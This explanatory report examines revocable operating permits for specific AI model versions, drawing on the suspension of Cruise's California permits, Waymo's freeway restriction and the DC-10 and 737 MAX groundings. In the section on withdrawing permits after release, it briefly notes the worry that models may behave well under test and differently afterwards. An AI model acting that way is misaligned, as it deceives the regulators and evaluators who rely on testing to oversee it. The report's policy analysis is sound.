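# Revocable Operating Permits for Specific AI Model Versions

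## What would it mean for an AI model to hold a permit that can be withdrawn?

A revocable operating permit is a proposed licence for a specific version of an AI model. A company could offer that version only while its permit was in force, and a regulator could narrow, suspend or end the permit after violations. The idea comes from transport. In October 2023 California suspended the permits under which the company Cruise ran driverless taxis, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) treats that suspension as the same kind of act as grounding an aircraft type. AI has one rough parallel so far. In June 2026 a US order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two named models from all users, but the order was an export-control directive, and there was no permit to suspend.

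A company would hold the permit, which would cover a specific version of a model. The model itself cannot hold a permit because it is a set of numbers with no legal duties.

### How a model becomes a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through a network of simple computing nodes. Each time the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between nodes. These strengths, called weights, determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights, for instance by fine-tuning the model on a large collection of radiological images or by rewarding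 the answers that human raters prefer. "Retraining" here means any later training that changes the weights, including fine-tuning.

A model version is one fixed set of weights that a developer releases under a name or identifier. Developers already track versions because customers who build on a model want it to behave consistently. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the model behind each identifier will stay the same for the identifier's lifetime. However, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* also describes aliases, which are convenience names that automatically move to the newest snapshot of a model. A customer who keeps using the same alias may therefore get answers from different weights over time.

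Most people use a model version only as part of a deployed system, which also includes instructions, filters, tools and settings. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some systems include a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. The company that runs a system may not be the one that trained the model. For example, a shop can build a customer-service chatbot that uses another firm's model over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and alter them.

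Changing a deployed system's instructions or filters does not change the model version, but retraining the model creates a new one, even if the name on the website stays the same.

### What suspension is, and what it is not

An authorization is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. "Permit" and "licence" mean the same thing here. Once the authorization ends, continuing the activity is itself a violation, and the regulator does not have to prove harm for each additional day of operation.

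A regulator's mildest step is a restriction, which lets the activity continue within narrower limits, such as fewer users or functions. A suspension withdraws the authorization temporarily, and the regulator reinstates it without a new application if the holder meets stated conditions. Revocation ends the authorization, so the holder must normally apply again.

Fines, recalls and injunctions can all follow from the same incident, but they work differently. A fine penalizes past conduct without stopping the activity. A product recall requires a manufacturer to fix a defect, which may not interrupt use of the product. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the remedy was an over-the-air software update, and Perez notes that every affected car stayed on the road.

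An injunction can stop an activity outright, but someone has to go to court to get one, and U.S. courts will not grant a preliminary injunction on a mere possibility of irreparable harm. An agency with the right statutory power can act first and defend its decision in court afterwards.

An injunction also covers only what it names. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a moratorium on deepwater drilling, and a district court blocked it. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. If a suspension names one model version, a developer could similarly withdraw that version and release an equivalent one.

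### Four things a permit can attach to

Every licensing scheme has to define what it licenses. According to Carpenter and Ezell (2024) in *An FDA for AI?*, drug regulation licenses the molecule even more than the firm, and the law helped make this clear by defining what counts as a new drug. An AI license could apply to at least four things: the developer, the model version, a use or place of operation, or the single deployed unit.

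In an invented case, a developer called Tern sells access to a model version, Tern-2. A pharmacy chain, a rival pharmacy, a bank and a furniture shop each build a customer-service assistant on it. When customers of the pharmacy chain ask whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, its assistant says yes. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and several customers end up in hospital. A regulator suspends the permit.

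| The permit attaches to | Who must stop doing what | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tern must stop offering every model it makes, so all four businesses lose their assistants | Models from other developers, including any with the same fault |
| The model version | Tern must stop serving Tern-2, and anyone else who runs a copy must stop too, whatever they use it for | Tern-1 and Tern-3; the pharmacy can switch to either |
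| A use or place | The pharmacy chain must stop using AI to advise on medicines, whichever model it has | The same assistant, for opening hours and deliveries; the rival pharmacy, under its own permit |
| The deployed unit | The pharmacy chain must switch off this one assistant | The rival pharmacy's assistant, on the same weights |

Whether a suspension removes the cause of an error depends on where the fault lies. If the fault is in the model's weights, suspending one pharmacy chain's assistant still leaves a rival's assistant able to give the same wrong answer. If the weights are sound and the chain had instructed its assistant never to refer anyone to a pharmacist, suspending Tern-2 also shuts down the assistants of a bank and a furniture shop for something the chain did. Carpenter and Ezell see this division of labour between developers and deployers as one of the difficulties AI poses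 for any approval regime. Businesses that deploy a model make choices that change its risk, but they often lack the expertise and the access to the developer's private information needed to test it properly.

Two of the four categories, unit and place, fit software less neatly than they fit cars. A car is a physical unit with a number stamped on it, but copies of a model start and stop on servers all day, so the closest equivalent is one operator's deployed system. For place, a driverless-car permit can refer to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the car is designed to drive. The equivalent for a chatbot would be something like a country, a hospital ward or a class of users.

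### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing entered the mainstream AI debate on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee heard from OpenAI head Sam Altman, IBM's Christina Montgomery and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposes licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and suggested an agency that "issues them a license and can take it away". Altman agreed that the agency should "clearly" have that power.

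Of the other two witnesses, Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a monitoring body with the authority "to call things back". Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though under Graham's questioning she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman answered that he had much more powerful future systems in mind and that the models of the day did not need licensing.

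So the power to take a licence away was there from the start. Most of the detail in the written proposals, though, concerned what a developer must do before release. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the prepared statement for the same hearing, asked for "licensing or registration requirements for development and release". In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, recommended considering a licence to deploy the riskiest models widely, and possibly another to develop them. It presented licensing as the preventive alternative to after-the-fact penalties. It included revocation as a sanction for particularly egregious cases, modelled on banking licences. According to a footnote, a government could license either the activity or the entity, but the paper did not choose between them.

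Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences tied more to the company than to the model. Their September 2023 outline, recorded in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body. Licences would have depended on the developer's programmes for risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described licences for each stage of a model's life, starting with the data centre. Under that plan, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it.

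Industry support did not last. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that Altman and three other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Altman asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). By June 2026, the White House had issued an executive order whose section on new models disclaims any mandatory licensing or permitting requirement for their development.

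### Permission before release, withdrawal after it

Most of these proposals share some form of what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The possibility of a veto leads firms to test more than they otherwise would. It also gives even a profitable firm reason to behave well, because its next product will need approval too.

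A permit can instead depend on conduct after release. A regulator could grant it on registration alone, without tests, and the scheme would still have force as long as the regulator could withdraw the permit. Regulators can also combine approval before release with the power to withdraw it afterward. The FDA, for example, approves drugs before sale and can remove them from the market later. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, with authorization as "a continuing state, not a one-time approval". A certificate could lapse if a serious incident occurred, if its evidence turned out to be wrong or incomplete, if a change took the system beyond its approved scope, or if the regulator changed its thresholds.

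The main reason to want the power to withdraw a permit after release is that testing before release misses things. Smith, who favours licensing before release, still thinks many carefully tested models will probably show new capabilities and weaknesses once in use. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that training may produce models that behave well under test and differently afterwards. Such a power also seems to fill a gap. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 that he kept. The missing element was mostly technical for physical harms, but mostly legal or institutional for informational harms, the category closest to the pharmacy's bad advice. Machine coding makes the exact share uncertain, but the contrast is useful because many systems have an off switch that no official has the authority to use.

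If a regulator waits to see how a model behaves before suspending its permit, some people will be exposed to the risks first, as the first patients to take a new drug are. Suspension can't stop thieves from using a model they copied before its release, a risk that *Frontier AI Regulation* gives as a reason to license development as well as deployment. It also seems unlikely to retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. And it depends on monitoring after release, which even drug regulators struggle with after decades of practice. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the manufacturers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

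### Triggers, sameness and retraining

One of three problems in drafting a version permit is deciding what should trigger a suspension. Tern-2 might give millions of answers a day, and some will be wrong. The drafter has to specify how many harmful answers justify a suspension, how serious they must be, and what proof is required, as well as what Tern must show to get the permit back. Existing law offers little to copy. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.

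The problem of sameness is deciding which other models the order covers. Tern may sell Tern-2 under a second name, or offer a smaller model that it trained on Tern-2's answers. The rival pharmacy may have fine-tuned its own copy. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators also need to judge sameness when they weigh evidence, because evidence about one system counts against another only if the two are similar enough to compare.

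The third problem is retraining, which is often how a developer would fix the fault. A version is one fixed set of weights, so if Tern trains the ibuprofen error out of Tern-2, the repaired model is a different version and the suspended permit does not cover it. On a strict reading, Tern could get the permit reinstated only by making a repair outside the weights, such as adding a classifier that blocks questions about medicines. If it repaired the model itself, it would have to apply for a new permit. On a loose reading, Tern could alter the weights slightly, call the result Tern-2.1 and resume sales within the week without fixing the error. The rules would need a threshold between these two readings. Product law calls this threshold "substantial modification", meaning a change large enough to require a new assessment or approval.

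## What did California suspend when it took Cruise off the road?

California suspended two permits held by Cruise, and neither order mentions a version of Cruise's software. The permits covered Cruise as a manufacturer, its listed vehicles and the conditions in which they could drive. The best-known precedent for a version permit is therefore closer to a developer's licence, limited by place and use. It is still useful because California has had to decide what happens to a permit when the vehicles' software keeps changing.

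### The collision and the video

Two California agencies license robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run autonomous cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers commercially. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), received its deployment permit from the DMV on 30 September 2021, the same day as its rival Waymo. A deployment permit lets a company offer the technology commercially, while a testing permit limits what it can earn from the public (California DMV, 2021).

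The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the collision. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unknown vehicle struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again.

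Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them footage from the car's cameras that ended at the first stop. Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again, and the DMV found out only from another government agency. The DMV asked for the rest of the video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the permits eleven days later.

### Two orders with different reasons

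The DMV suspended the deployment permit on two grounds. The first was unsafe performance, because the pullover suggested that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian. The second was misrepresentation of safety information. The DMV wrote that Cruise had left out the pullover, which hindered the agency's ability to evaluate the vehicles.

A version permit could address the first ground, since a developer can correct unsafe behaviour by changing the software. Changing the software would not resolve the second, so a scheme that licensed only versions would need another rule for developers that withhold evidence. It could perhaps make full disclosure a condition of every permit a developer holds.

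In a separate order, the California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel. The car in the collision had been operating under the deployment permit, but its behaviour made the DMV concerned that the test cars had the same weakness. The DMV considered the test cars an unreasonable risk until it could decide whether they were safe. The order does not compare the software in the two fleets, and the DMV left Cruise to show that the test cars did not share the fault.

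| Authorization | What it allowed | Effect of the action on 24 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| DMV deployment permit | Commercial operation without a driver | Suspended, with five days to request a hearing |
| DMV driverless testing permit | Tests with nobody at the wheel | Suspended, with 60 days to request a hearing |
| DMV permit for testing with a safety driver | Tests with a person ready to take over | Unaffected |
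| CPUC passenger authorizations | Passenger service, with or without a driver | Suspended |

Both DMV orders took effect immediately, and requesting a hearing would not have delayed either. For the deployment permit, the DMV had to hold any hearing within 21 days of a written request. Constitutional due process also affects how soon a state must give a licence holder a hearing. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit.

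To get the permits back, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". The orders set no test, mileage or deadline for meeting this condition. The California DMV said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it had given Cruise the steps for applying for reinstatement, and that "there is no set time for a suspension".

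Because Cruise held several permits, the DMV could stop its driverless operation and still let it test with a human in the car. The 2023 rules offered no graded restrictions, but having a separate permit for each stage gave the DMV a similar option.

### From suspension to closure

The CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2024) lists three Cruise programmes as suspended from the same day, 24 October 2023: a driverless pilot, a driverless commercial service, and a commercial service with a human driver. Cruise could therefore still test with a safety driver, but it could not run a commercial passenger service in those cars.

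In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that a car in a similar crash would stay where it was instead of pulling over. The update addressed the DMV's first ground for the suspension, but Cruise did not get its driverless permits back.

In 2024, Cruise received three penalties, all for what it had told officials rather than for how its car had driven. The CPUC approved a $112,500 payment, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, obtained $1.5 million through a consent order. Cruise also admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

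Cruise meanwhile resumed driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people behind the wheel. In September 2024 it announced a return to the San Francisco Bay Area, also with people behind the wheel, which its remaining DMV permit allowed. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, differs on these points. It dates GM's announcement to October 2024 and describes Cruise's permit as "revoked," although a later passage calls the action a suspension. The DMV's orders use "suspended" throughout, and the CPUC's public list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, also marks Cruise's authorization as suspended.

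Suspension and revocation are closer in California than in most licensing systems, because the DMV can lift either once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has dealt with the problem. The distinction made little practical difference for Cruise, which would have no robotaxi service to reinstate by the time its CPUC permit was due to expire in June 2027.

### What the permit covers

The California DMV's *Application for Permit to Deploy Autonomous Vehicles on Public Streets* (2025) requires the manufacturer to give its name and licence number and to identify each vehicle "by make and model". The vehicle section has no space for a software version. The applicant must also acknowledge that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the operational design domain it has disclosed.

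An operational design domain can be very specific. When the CPUC first allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides, it authorized 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Cruise could not offer the service in hail, sleet or snow, or in heavy rain, fog or smoke.

According to a filing by Cruise (2022), the company asked the DMV for a larger operating domain on 24 March 2022 and received approval almost nine months later, on 15 December. The CPUC also required Cruise to come back to it before expanding its hours, area, road types, speed range or weather conditions, or making any other operational change that would "materially affect" the approaches in its passenger safety plan. That last condition is broad enough to cover some software updates, although Cruise would have had to judge for itself which updates were material.

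The DMV relies on a list instead. Section 228.12 of the rules it adopted in April 2026, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires a manufacturer to file an amended application and wait for approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- operating at a different or additional level of automation, on the standard scale that runs from driver assistance to full self-driving
- driving on a new type of road
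- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- driving in a new geographic area
- removing a restricted condition that the permit identifies, such as fog or snow
- adding a different make or model of vehicle
- changing the days or hours of operation

An amendment costs $3,275 in fees, but producing the evidence is a much larger burden. The manufacturer must update its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe. It must also complete at least 25,000 miles of autonomous test driving for an ordinary car, or at least 250,000 for a heavy truck. The law firm Covington warns that manufacturers may need to allow for the resulting delay when they plan technical changes.

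An ordinary software update is not on the list. If an update lets a car drive on freeways for the first time, the manufacturer needs an amended permit because the road type has changed. An update that replaces the part of the software that recognizes pedestrians could easily matter more to them, but section 228.12 does not require an amended permit for it if the car keeps to the same roads, speeds and hours.

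The DMV pays closer attention to hardware. Waymo's permit covers two vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, and Waymo (2026) describes the same operational design domain for both. According to a separate Waymo filing, the DMV had approved the Ojai under its earlier name, Zeekr. Waymo needed permission to put its driving system in another model of car, but the list has no similar requirement for installing a new driving system in the same car.

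The rules also require a manufacturer to certify that it will update its software when safety requires it and by the date any relevant change in traffic law takes effect. The manufacturer must have a process for continually updating its maps. For cars that customers own or lease, it must not allow the automated driving system to run on public roads until the car has the available updates that the manufacturer has validated and released.

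For those customers, the old version becomes unlawful to use. A version permit would instead hold back the new version, so a regulator that also wanted prompt safety fixes would need a fast way to approve them.

California instead checks for problems after it has issued the permit. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the life of a driving system. The department also plans to rely on regular operating data and on its power to demand information about incidents. This avoids a queue of applications for routine updates, but the public may be the first to encounter a bad update.

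### Where software versions matter

California's rules come closest to suspending a specific version when there is a federal recall. If NHTSA has an open recall on a manufacturer's automated driving system, the DMV may suspend the deployment permit immediately, but only for the vehicles that NHTSA counts as subject to the recall. When a recall covers cars running a particular software release, the suspension would in effect apply to that release, and cars with a different release could stay on the road. This depends on the federal regulator having already worked out which vehicles have the defect.

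After an incident, the DMV can also demand the software version number of the automated driving system, through either a Preliminary Information Notice or a Request for Information. The manufacturer may have to identify all incidents of the same type and describe what it has done to prevent more. With those answers, the DMV could check whether a problem began with one release or persisted through several. However, the version number does not limit what the permit allows.

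The DMV may also suspend a permit immediately if the manufacturer deploys a vehicle with autonomous functions that it left out of its application. A software update could lead to suspension under this rule if it adds a function, but not if it only changes how an existing function works. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to declare, for example, whether a model can operate a computer by itself. The rule would be harder to apply to models, because developers often discover abilities they did not plan.

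In the case of Pony.ai, another autonomous-car company, the fault was entirely in the software. The State Assembly paper quotes a research report on an October 2021 collision in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Because of small rounding errors, a diagnostic function had wrongly flagged a mismatch in the car's location data. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

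Pony.ai corrected the code immediately. NHTSA accepted the correction as a sufficient remedy for the three recalled cars and saw no need to remove them permanently from the road. The DMV took longer to restore permission. According to the State Assembly paper, it reinstated Pony.ai's permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver. The DMV also suspended the company's permission over its test drivers' safety violations, although the paper's dates for these steps are hard to reconcile. The paper also describes the DMV's first action as "revoked", but it may be using the word loosely, as it does for Cruise.

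NHTSA had to decide whether a specific defect still existed, and corrected code was enough to resolve that. The DMV also had to consider how Cruise chose and supervised its drivers, because it was deciding whether the company should operate on public roads. Anyone designing a version permit would have to decide which of these judgments to require for reinstatement.

### The graded powers of 2026

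In August 2023 the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. According to the State Assembly paper, the DMV's only formal tools were suspension and revocation. It instead negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet. The collision that led to the suspension happened less than two months later.

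Nobody can know whether a stronger restriction in August would have prevented the October collision. A smaller fleet makes a rare failure less frequent, but each remaining car would still have had the software that made the car pull over with a person underneath. Cutting the fleet works better for a problem such as blocked streets, where the number of cars is part of the harm, than for a serious fault in every car.

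The 2026 rules give the DMV formal power to impose the kind of limits agreed in August 2023. When the DMV judges that a problem does not require a full suspension or revocation, it may reduce a company's fleet, operational design domain or hours. It may also require a test driver or support worker in each car. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions limits on speed and weather. To end a restriction, the company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

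These measures translate fairly well to AI services. A regulator could cap the number of users, ban a use such as medical advice, or require a person to approve each action before the model takes it.

The new rules also changed when the DMV can act immediately. For many violations, including late answers to an information request, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. It may skip the notice in listed cases. In 2023, it could do so if it considered the vehicles "not safe for the public's operation", the ground it used against Cruise. Under the new version, it must determine that deployment under the permit "poses an imminent hazard".

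"Imminent hazard" sounds like a stricter standard. It suggests that harm could come soon, whereas a regulator might consider a car unsafe because of a fault that rarely matters. Misrepresentation remains a separate ground for immediate suspension, so the DMV could still act against a company that concealed part of a crash video, even without showing an imminent hazard. The clause on immediate restrictions also has a drafting flaw. It applies to deployment permits but refers to a hazard from "the conduct of autonomous vehicle testing", wording that seems to belong in the testing rules.

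Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic violations. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The State Assembly paper gives the start date as 1 January, but the rules and the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) both give 1 July.

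A notice records the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the car's licence plate, and confirmation that the autonomous technology was engaged. It does not have to include the software version, so the DMV must ask for it separately. It also carries no set penalty. The State Assembly paper contrasts this with human drivers, who pay fines and lose their licences after a certain number of violations. The DMV has not set a number of notices that puts a manufacturer's permit at risk. It may have good reason not to, since a fleet that drives millions of miles will collect more notices than any single driver, even if it drives better.

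### The Waymo freeway restriction

The DMV used its new powers against Waymo in November 2026. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the two incidents that preceded the order. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it.

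On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California's freeways. The restriction applies to both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

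The new restriction applied only where the DMV had seen the problem. Waymo's cars could continue on ordinary streets, and the company could still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Under the 2023 rules, the DMV would have had to either seek Waymo's voluntary agreement or suspend a permit that also covered city streets.

The order applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101. But stopping everywhere would make sense if its cars had the same weakness in every city.

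Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. This condition is more specific than the one in the Cruise orders, but it doesn't specify how many miles or simulated encounters would count as proof, and the department has given no timetable.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem after its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026. It paused freeway rides, recalled its robotaxis and resumed freeway service later in the year. Groveman cited the earlier "restrictions and corrective actions" to explain why the DMV acted again. The software had presumably changed between May and November. If California had issued a separate permit for each release, the November release might have started with a clean record. The permit instead stayed with Waymo through the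 changes, so the DMV could treat the new incidents as a repeated failure.

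## How do aircraft and vehicle approvals deal with a flaw shared by a whole design?

Aviation authorities license an aircraft's design, with a type certificate, separately from each aircraft built to it and from the airline that flies it. If the design has a dangerous flaw, they can ground every aircraft of that design at once, whoever owns it. California's permit for Cruise included no separate licence for the design and largely left out the software. A type certificate is a closer precedent for a permit attached to one version of an AI model.

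### The layers of permission

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues all of these permissions. According to the National Academies, the FAA's certification service, which does not oversee airlines, handles the first three in the table.

| Permission | What it covers | What stops if the FAA withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | Approval of new aircraft built to the design; existing aircraft lose the standard they must match |
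| Production certificate | The manufacturer's ability to build to the design | Production under that certificate |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | Flights by that aircraft |
| Operating certificate | The airline | Flights by that airline, whatever aircraft it has |

Under the statute quoted in Alan Armstrong Law's *When Is an Aircraft Airworthy?*, an aircraft qualifies for an airworthiness certificate only if it "conforms to its type certificate" and is in condition for safe operation. The type certificate covers the design, so a fault in the approved drawings or software puts every aircraft built to that design in doubt, whereas a cracked wing can disqualify a single aircraft.

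The FAA can suspend any of these certificates. It normally has to give the holder its reasons and a chance to answer first, but in an emergency it can act at once. It deals with most design flaws by leaving every certificate in place and issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, sometimes before the next flight.

### The DC-10 in 1979

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) explains why the aircraft could not recover. The engine tore away with its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing, and cut the hydraulic lines to the slats, movable panels that add lift at low speed. The slats on the outer left wing retracted. The pilots, whose warning systems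 had lost power, flew at the prescribed speed for an engine failure, which was 6 knots too slow for the damaged wing.

On 28 May the FAA first told airlines to check the pylons for cracks, and over the next week it twice ordered further checks. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* describes a grounding that covered only aircraft whose mechanics had used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon. An airline passengers' association went to court to demand that the FAA ground all DC-10s.

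On the evening of 5 June the FAA confirmed cracks in two American Airlines DC-10s that the first inspections had missed. At 2:20 the next morning the agency's head decided to suspend the type certificate. Under the same order, the airworthiness certificate of every US-registered DC-10 was no longer in effect, according to the D.C. Circuit's *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981). There were 138 of these aircraft at eight US airlines, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

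The FAA based its suspension of the DC-10 on continuing reports of cracks and on a preliminary audit suggesting that the pylon "may not comply" with the rule on metal fatigue. It did not have to prove that the design was defective. The suspension was to last until the FAA found that the aircraft met the certification standards.

Investigators later put much of the blame on maintenance. American Airlines had used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as a single unit, although the manufacturer recommended removing the engine first. A small misalignment could push the pylon against a fitting on the wing and crack the pylon. The NTSB found that all nine cases of this damage involved a forklift, and that the original fatigue assessment had met the requirements of its time.

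Suspending the design's certificate still seems reasonable. Mechanics could damage the pylon too easily, and the slats had no mechanical lock to hold them in place once the hydraulics failed. When the FAA certified the DC-10, nobody had considered what else would fail if a pylon came off, so the design could meet every rule and still be dangerous.

Continental Airlines had already cracked two pylons in a similar way, in December 1978 and February 1979. It repaired both and attributed the damage to maintenance error, and no regulation required it to tell the FAA. In a notice to other airlines, the manufacturer mentioned the first case but did not explain how the damage had happened. An AI regulator would have the same gap in its information if each business using a model treated a bad answer as its own local mistake.

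On 13 July, after 37 days, the FAA lifted the suspension and issued directives that airlines had to carry out before each aircraft flew again. Mechanics had to inspect the pylons and slats, and repeat various checks at intervals of 100 to 3,000 flying hours. Airlines had to modify the stall warning to use sensors on both sides of the aircraft. If mechanics installed an engine and pylon as one unit again, the aircraft would count as unairworthy.

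The FAA might have lost the suspension anyway. *Blow to DC10 hopes* (The Press, 1979) reported on 12 July that a ruling would end the suspension within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. The FAA's lawyer said the agency would appeal, and that a separate order would keep the DC-10s grounded in the meantime.

European regulators agreed on an inspection programme, and Britain cleared its own DC-10s to fly again on 19 June, but the FAA kept foreign DC-10s out of US airspace until 13 July. The D.C. Circuit later ruled that ban unlawful. Under the Chicago Convention, a country must accept another's airworthiness certificates unless the requirements behind them fall below international minimum standards, and the FAA had never alleged that they did. No comparable treaty covers AI models, so one country could ban a version that another considers repaired.

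### The 737 MAX in 2019

Forty years later the FAA grounded another airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX, without suspending its type certificate. The emergency order of 13 March 2019, published as FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), prohibited US airlines from flying the plane and anyone from flying it in US territory.

A Lion Air Boeing 737 Max 8 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max 8 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The FAA did not yet know the cause when it grounded the aircraft, but new information from the Ethiopian wreckage and refined satellite data on the flight path together showed "some similarities" between the crashes and a possible shared cause. According to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*, the FAA had previously maintained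 that it had no data showing the aircraft to be unsafe, and some 40 countries had already barred it.

Both crashes involved the 737-8, but the FAA also grounded the 737-9 because the two models had nearly identical design features. It let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, and it allowed special permits for flights without passengers, such as trips to a repair base. Boeing could also get experimental certificates to test changes to the design.

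Suspending a type certificate affects the manufacturer first, so in 1979 the FAA also had to end the individual aircraft certificates. The 2019 order instead bound the aircraft's operators, and an airline that ignored it risked losing its operating certificate. If several companies run an AI model on their own computers, an order to operators might similarly reach further than an order to the developer, provided the regulator knows who the operators are.

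The FAA traced the fault to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air read much too high. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had required airlines only to revise the flight manual so that pilots would know how to respond.

The repair took much longer. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software that compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It also lets MCAS act only once each time the sensors detect a high angle, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column. Airlines had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight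 with each aircraft. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union jointly concluded that pilots needed training in a full flight simulator.

Some commenters on the draft directive, including families of the Ethiopian victims, objected to the basic design and availability of MCAS. The FAA replied that the aircraft could continue to fly and land safely even if MCAS failed. It treated the new software as a complete replacement with its own part number, so the approved design specified the software as precisely as a physical part.

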